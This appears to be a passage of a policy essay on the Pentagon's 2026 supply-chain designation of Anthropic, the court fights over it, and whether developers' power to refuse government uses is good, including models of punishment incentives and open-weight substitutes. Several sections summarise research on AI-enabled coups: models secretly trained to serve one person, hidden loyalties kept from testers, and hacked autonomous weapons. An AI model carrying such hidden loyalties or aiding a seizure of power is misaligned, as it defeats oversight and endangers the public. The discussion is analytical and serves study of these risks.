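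On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those urging the court to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. The court had not yet ruled on the request.

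If the ruling stands, it will reach well beyond Anthropic. The National Law Review article on the ban suggests the government could designate a software company merely because it can cut off a customer that doesn't pay. A second National Law Review article, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026), concludes that the government may now be able to use the 2018 law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The same reasoning might even apply to an open-weight publisher that trains refusals into its models.

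### Milder measures and other models

Both laws required Hegseth to find that "less intrusive measures" weren't reasonably available, and both courts considered whether he had done so properly. Lin found that he had offered only boilerplate, and she thought the Pentagon could have removed Claude through ordinary procurement, especially with Anthropic's help. The 2010 law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to committees discussed none.

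The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding under the 2018 law. According to the National Law Review article on the ban, the majority thought he could reasonably prefer a "clean break" to a slow and expensive review of every system that used Claude. The majority also thought that ending Anthropic's contracts for the same security reasons would have been just as stigmatising. Cancelling the Pentagon's own contracts may have carried the same stigma, but it wouldn't have stopped contractors from using Claude in defence work.

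The courts also disagreed about what Anthropic's commercial success meant. The D.C. Circuit doubted that the designation had done much harm, because Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to the company's growth after March, because by then she had blocked the measures in her case. But the designation before the D.C. Circuit stayed in force during that growth. On 8 April the court had refused to suspend it, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's growth therefore suggests that it could survive exclusion from defence work, but doesn't show what Hegseth's broader ban would have done.

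Neither court seems to have examined whether another model could do Claude's work. Lin recorded Hegseth's remark about having many other vendors, and her March injunction left the Pentagon free to switch to them, but she didn't compare their models with Claude. The National Law Review account of the D.C. Circuit's reasoning describes no such comparison either. The milder-measures test is whether the Pentagon could have reduced the claimed risk in a less drastic way, and applying it doesn't require judging the alternatives to Claude.

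Unlike the FBI, which had to show that it needed Apple, a government that excludes a supplier doesn't have to prove need. A good substitute makes it easier to drop the supplier completely, so it probably helps the government in practice and does little to hurt its case in court.

### Whether good substitutes make coercion more likely

If a government can easily replace a developer, it has less need to coerce that developer. But it also loses less by banning the developer, so it has less reason to refrain from coercion. Which effect is stronger depends on the capability gap and on why officials want to punish.

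Suppose a restriction costs a government $1 million a month, and the best unrestricted substitute is worth less than the developer's model by an amount that could be above or below that. A government that isn't trying to punish the developer will accept the restriction or switch, whichever costs less. Banning the developer forces the government to use the substitute even when accepting the restriction would cost less.

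The government also has four other suppliers. Each has a 30 per cent chance of demanding a similar restriction, which falls to 10 per cent if it sees the first developer punished. The ban therefore prevents 0.8 refusals on average. The table covers two years, assumes the same gap for every supplier, and leaves out switching and legal costs.

| Gap per month | Cost of one refusal without punishment | Savings from deterring other suppliers | Extra cost of the ban | Net gain from punishing |
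|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | None |
| $0.5 million | $12 million | $9.6 million | None | $9.6 million |
| $1 million | $24 million | $19.2 million | None | $19.2 million |
| $1.5 million | $24 million | $19.2 million | $12 million | $7.2 million |
| $2 million | $24 million | $19.2 million | $24 million | −$4.8 million |
| $3 million | $24 million | $19.2 million | $48 million | −$28.8 million |

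A government gains most from punishing a developer when the quality gap between the developer's model and the open-weight substitute is moderate. If there is no gap, the government can replace any developer that refuses, so it gains nothing from frightening the others. If the gap is large, the government loses too much by banning the developer's model. Punishment therefore becomes more likely as the substitute improves from very poor to fairly good, and less likely as it improves further to excellent.

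The result is different if officials want to hurt the developer for political reasons. An official who values doing so at $10 million, and doesn't care about deterrence, will favour a ban whenever the gap is below about $1.4 million a month. This official would still want to punish the developer if the substitute were perfect, and the ban would then cost nothing.

The Pentagon's conduct partly fits the first pattern. When Hegseth banned Anthropic, other developers' general-purpose models were close to Claude in quality, and the Pentagon could keep using its installed copy while it switched. When Mythos appeared in April with abilities that seemed hard to replace, the White House started talking to Anthropic about working together. But the Pentagon didn't lift its designation, and one dispute isn't enough to tell whether deterrence or politics mattered more.

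The table also leaves out the harm to other suppliers. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that the measures had led to terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier that fears a sudden designation may charge more or keep its best products out of government systems. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the Pentagon would also be less believable the next time it applied the label to a company with real ties to a foreign adversary. Eight technology companies still signed agreements with the Pentagon in May, so any such harm was not enough to drive them away.

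An open-weight model could reduce the temptation to punish if the government used it only for the forbidden task and kept the developer's model for everything else. In the earlier example, that cut the cost of a restriction from $1 million to $0.4 million a month. With the other figures unchanged, punishment would then be worthwhile only at gaps below about $0.7 million a month, down from $1.8 million. The government would gain less by deterring other refusals and lose more by giving up the developer's model for its other work.

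## Whether a weaker developer is a good thing

A good substitute lets a government do what a developer has refused to help with. Some people welcome this because they think elected officials should decide how the state uses lawful tools. Others fear it because a developer's refusal may be one of the few things that stop officials from abusing a powerful technology.

### The case for elected governments

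Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, quote a CBS News report in which Emil Michael said the US military's rules can't be "in the hands of one private company". American voters can replace a president and Congress can refuse to fund a military programme, but neither can replace a developer's chief executive. Russ Roberts, interviewing Dean Ball for EconTalk (2026), summed up the government's side similarly, saying that the Pentagon is responsible for keeping Americans safe, so a company shouldn't dictate what it may do to protect them.

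Ball pointed out that the government had agreed to the restrictions. The Biden administration accepted them in 2024, and Trump's Pentagon signed a very similar contract with the same two limits in 2025. Ball added that a missile contract doesn't entitle the buyer to all lawful uses either. His argument answers the complaint that Anthropic overruled the government, at least for the period before the Pentagon changed its mind. The argument is less convincing if the Pentagon agreed only because no other developer could supply its classified networks.

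Toh and Mullins worry more about dependence on the whole technology industry than about Anthropic's two restrictions. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms on which companies made weapons. From the late 1970s, the government outsourced more of this work and lost much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, for example, although taxpayers paid for its development. The military mostly rents its AI, so it has limited means of checking the models and data behind decisions about whom to strike.

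Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise, starting with the data systems that feed military AI. They would still buy commercial technology, and they accept that the change would be inefficient and expensive at first. The change would weaken developers, and it could help Congress, which can question officials more usefully if those officials understand their own systems. But a public system gives the public more control only if legislators and judges oversee it. If only the president oversaw it, the government would have removed the contractor's veto without putting another check in its place.

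### The case for a supplier that can refuse

In his February statement, Amodei wrote that US agencies can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He thought this was legal only because the law hadn't caught up with AI, which can combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Ball said on EconTalk that the same law used to be less dangerous because someone had to spend time analysing the data. A weather app might sell its users' locations to anyone who paid, but agencies analysed them only for important targets.

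Suppose an agency's analyst needs two days to build one person's profile from purchased records. A thousand analysts, each working 220 days a year, could profile 110,000 people annually and would need about 3,100 years to cover 340 million Americans. If a model could do the job for $1 a person, the agency could profile everyone for $340 million. The shortage of analysts would then no longer protect people from being profiled, even though the law had not changed.

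A contract for all lawful uses might permit this. Ball asked who decides what "lawful" means, and said the administration's answer was that it would decide until someone stopped it. A developer's refusal takes effect immediately, but a court can't act until someone sues.

On weapons, Amodei argued instead that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. He also said the Pentagon hadn't accepted his offer of joint research. Anthropic probably knows its models' weaknesses better than its customers do. But the Pentagon knows more about weapons and can run its own tests, so its judgment deserves more weight here than on surveillance, where officials' interests may conflict with those of the people they watch.

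Ball also thought America gains commercially from companies independent of the state. When he worked in government, he told foreign officials who distrusted Washington to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft. Large Chinese technology companies find it harder to make the same case, he said, because foreigners assume they are assets of the Chinese military. Foreign customers would start to see an American developer that can't refuse its own government in a similar way.

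### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a more alarming case for checks on governments in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. Replacing them with AI systems could remove this obstacle. Military systems might put a leader's orders above the law, or a developer might secretly train them to serve one person. A few people might also have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skills in hacking, weapons design or political strategy. According to the paper, all of this would require AI much more capable than any that existed in April 2025.

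"AI-Enabled Coups" names the leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to use AI to seize power. Weakening a developer could therefore make a country safer. But the paper also recommends that developers put protective rules into government contracts, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. It recommends that these contracts give both sides real bargaining power, including a veto over particularly dangerous projects. A developer has little of that power if the government can replace it in a week.

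In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson compared the danger from companies with the danger from presidents. A company has its newest models to itself by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily to get exclusive access. But a company would have to hide its model's secret loyalty from every tester, possibly for years. A president could install loyal systems openly and claim the legal authority to do so. Davidson didn't conclude that either danger was clearly greater.

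Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent developers, so that no single compromised supplier controls enough force for a coup. Rival developers' systems could also monitor one another. Hiring several contractors wouldn't provide these safeguards if they all used the same developer's models or, presumably, if they all built on the same open-weight model.

Having several suppliers makes it harder for a company to seize power, but it also makes it easier for a government to ignore any one company's refusal. The authors propose requiring the same protections from every developer through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. A president who wanted loyal systems would be unlikely to include those protections in procurement terms, so legislation would matter most in the case the authors fear.

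### Open weights without a gatekeeper

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a dangerous capability is most likely to lead to a coup when only one actor has it. Making every capability public would solve that problem, but they consider some military capabilities too dangerous to publish. They would give powerful hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems and make most skills in strategy and analysis public.

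A developer can't enforce these distinctions in an open-weight model. It can remove a skill before release, but it can't limit the skill to defenders, because everyone who downloads the model gets the same abilities. Anyone competent can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

For a citizen, a small country or a company that fears losing access to a closed model, this is the insurance that Ball wants. On Interconnects, Nathan Lambert mentioned the opposite worry, that the Pentagon could use an open model for any purpose it liked. He found both arguments a little clichéd. They are compatible, because an open model that protects a citizen from her government also lets that government act without the developer's consent.

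A government will usually gain more from an open-weight model than a dissident will. A dissident with one computer can run only a small, weak model, while a ministry with 10,000 chips can run many copies of the best one. Forethought warns of a similar situation, in which many people have access to a model but only a few have enough computing power to get its best results. The dissident still gains an assistant that the government can't switch off through its developer, which may matter more to her than having the best model.

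Open weights also weaken one defence against foreign dictators. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that developers could refuse to sell to countries at high risk of a coup. Davidson added that they could instead sell models with safeguards against assisting a coup. He feared that either measure would only delay the problem, because China would eventually sell its own systems to autocracies. For work that open-weight models can do well, a lag of four to eight months means the delay would be short.

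### The same request from two governments

Suppose two ministries in different countries use the same developer's model under identical contracts. Each asks the developer to help match purchased phone-location records to names. In the first country, parliament has authorised the search, a judge supervises it, and officials want to warn people who were near a toxic gas leak. The developer refuses because its chief executive has quarrelled with the minister. In the second country, officials want to arrest everyone who attended an opposition rally, and the developer refuses on principle.

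A strong developer stops both ministries, but both can get help from a good enough open-weight model. A rule allowing any lawful use doesn't reliably distinguish between them either, because the second ministry will call its search lawful until a court rules otherwise.

Several closed suppliers can do better, because other developers have no reason to share one executive's grudge but may share his principles. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing the first ministry and a 60 per cent chance of refusing the second.

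| Suppliers available | Chance that all refuse the lawful ministry | Chance that all refuse the abusive ministry |
|---|---|---|
| One closed model | 10% | 60% |
| Two closed models | 1% | 36% |
| Four closed models | 0.01% | 13% |
| Any of these and a good enough open-weight model | None | None |

Adding a second supplier cuts the lawful ministry's risk of getting no help by nine-tenths, but it also cuts the protection against the abusive ministry by two-fifths. Going from two suppliers to four helps the lawful ministry very little, because it already has a 99 per cent chance of getting help, but removes almost two-thirds of the remaining protection. These figures probably overstate the protection, since Anthropic's rivals accepted looser terms in 2026 and an abusive government can also threaten its suppliers.

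The result also depends on how common each kind of request is. If a country makes 50 lawful requests for every abusive one, adding the second supplier prevents 4.5 wrongful refusals for every 0.24 abuses it lets through. The country gains unless an abuse does more than about 19 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If abusive requests were more common, the country would gain only if each abuse did much less harm relative to a wrongful refusal. The mix of requests is hard to predict, because a government chooses its suppliers years before anyone knows who will be in office.

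A contract that lists the forbidden uses in advance also helps separate the two ministries. The developer can't add a new restriction after a quarrel, but it can still refuse a use it ruled out before signing. Anthropic's two restrictions were of this kind. Someone could therefore want developers to have less power to refuse on the spot and still want governments to honour restrictions they signed.

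### Whether courts and legislatures would act anyway

A developer's refusal is worth much less if courts and legislatures reliably stop abuses without it. The American record is mixed. The NSA collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk for years with a secret court's approval. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that it was about to intercept their communications. That June Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the phone-records programme. An appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end it the next month. The courts and Congress did eventually act against the collection, but only two years after someone else had exposed it.

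In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never passed it. Michael's supporters can argue that a company shouldn't impose a restriction that Congress considered and didn't adopt. Amodei's supporters can reply that a majority of the House saw the same gap in the law that he did.

A refusal can help the institutions even when it doesn't stop the government. Congress, judges and voters learned from Anthropic's public dispute that the Pentagon wanted terms without a ban on mass surveillance. The Pentagon found other suppliers, but the public still knew about the issue. If the Pentagon had quietly downloaded an open-weight model for the same work, no developer would have known there was anything to object to.

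### Whether companies refuse for good reasons

Anthropic's refusal in February was narrow and public, and the company lost business because of it. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another contractor. He claimed a right to withhold his company's product, which is more modest than claiming a right to decide what the military does.

Other refusals are harder to defend. Anthropic initially weakened Fable 5's answers to users building competing models, without telling them. Meta removed news from its Canadian services to avoid paying for it. A developer has the power to refuse because its model is better, but that isn't evidence of better judgment.

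Even a responsible developer may make decisions that belong to a government. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post written the month after Mythos appeared, praises Anthropic for giving Mythos to defenders first. But it objects that one company was deciding whose infrastructure deserved protection, without agreed criteria or democratic accountability. It predicts that governments will treat access to such models as a question of sovereignty, and that coup plotters will pressure or infiltrate whichever company controls them. Plotters would gain less from targeting a weaker developer.

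### How much misuse open weights would add

The same forum post predicts that open-weight models will gain hacking skills like those of Mythos, which could let a smaller group disrupt a country at a decisive moment. The July tests of Kimi K3 suggest a more limited danger for now, mainly to small, badly defended organisations. Forethought describes a far more serious danger, a coup in which someone hacks an army's autonomous weapons, but no army yet relies on large numbers of fully autonomous weapons.

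Keeping weights private wouldn't keep these skills from criminals and hostile states forever. Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. Forethought cites this figure and concludes that less wealthy groups can often match a frontier capability one to two years later. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train would cost about $110 million two years later. Open-weight models usually match the frontier sooner, within eight months, so their main effect may be to give attackers a dangerous skill about a year earlier.

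The harm done in that year depends on how fast defenders repair their systems. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in the software of 1,000 hospitals, and every three months half of the hospitals still exposed fix it. If an open-weight model gives criminals the same skill after six months, 250 hospitals are still exposed, compared with about 16 if criminals have to wait 18 months. If half of the exposed hospitals fixed the flaw every month instead, about 16 would be exposed after six months, so tripling the speed of repairs would protect as many hospitals as delaying the open model by a year.
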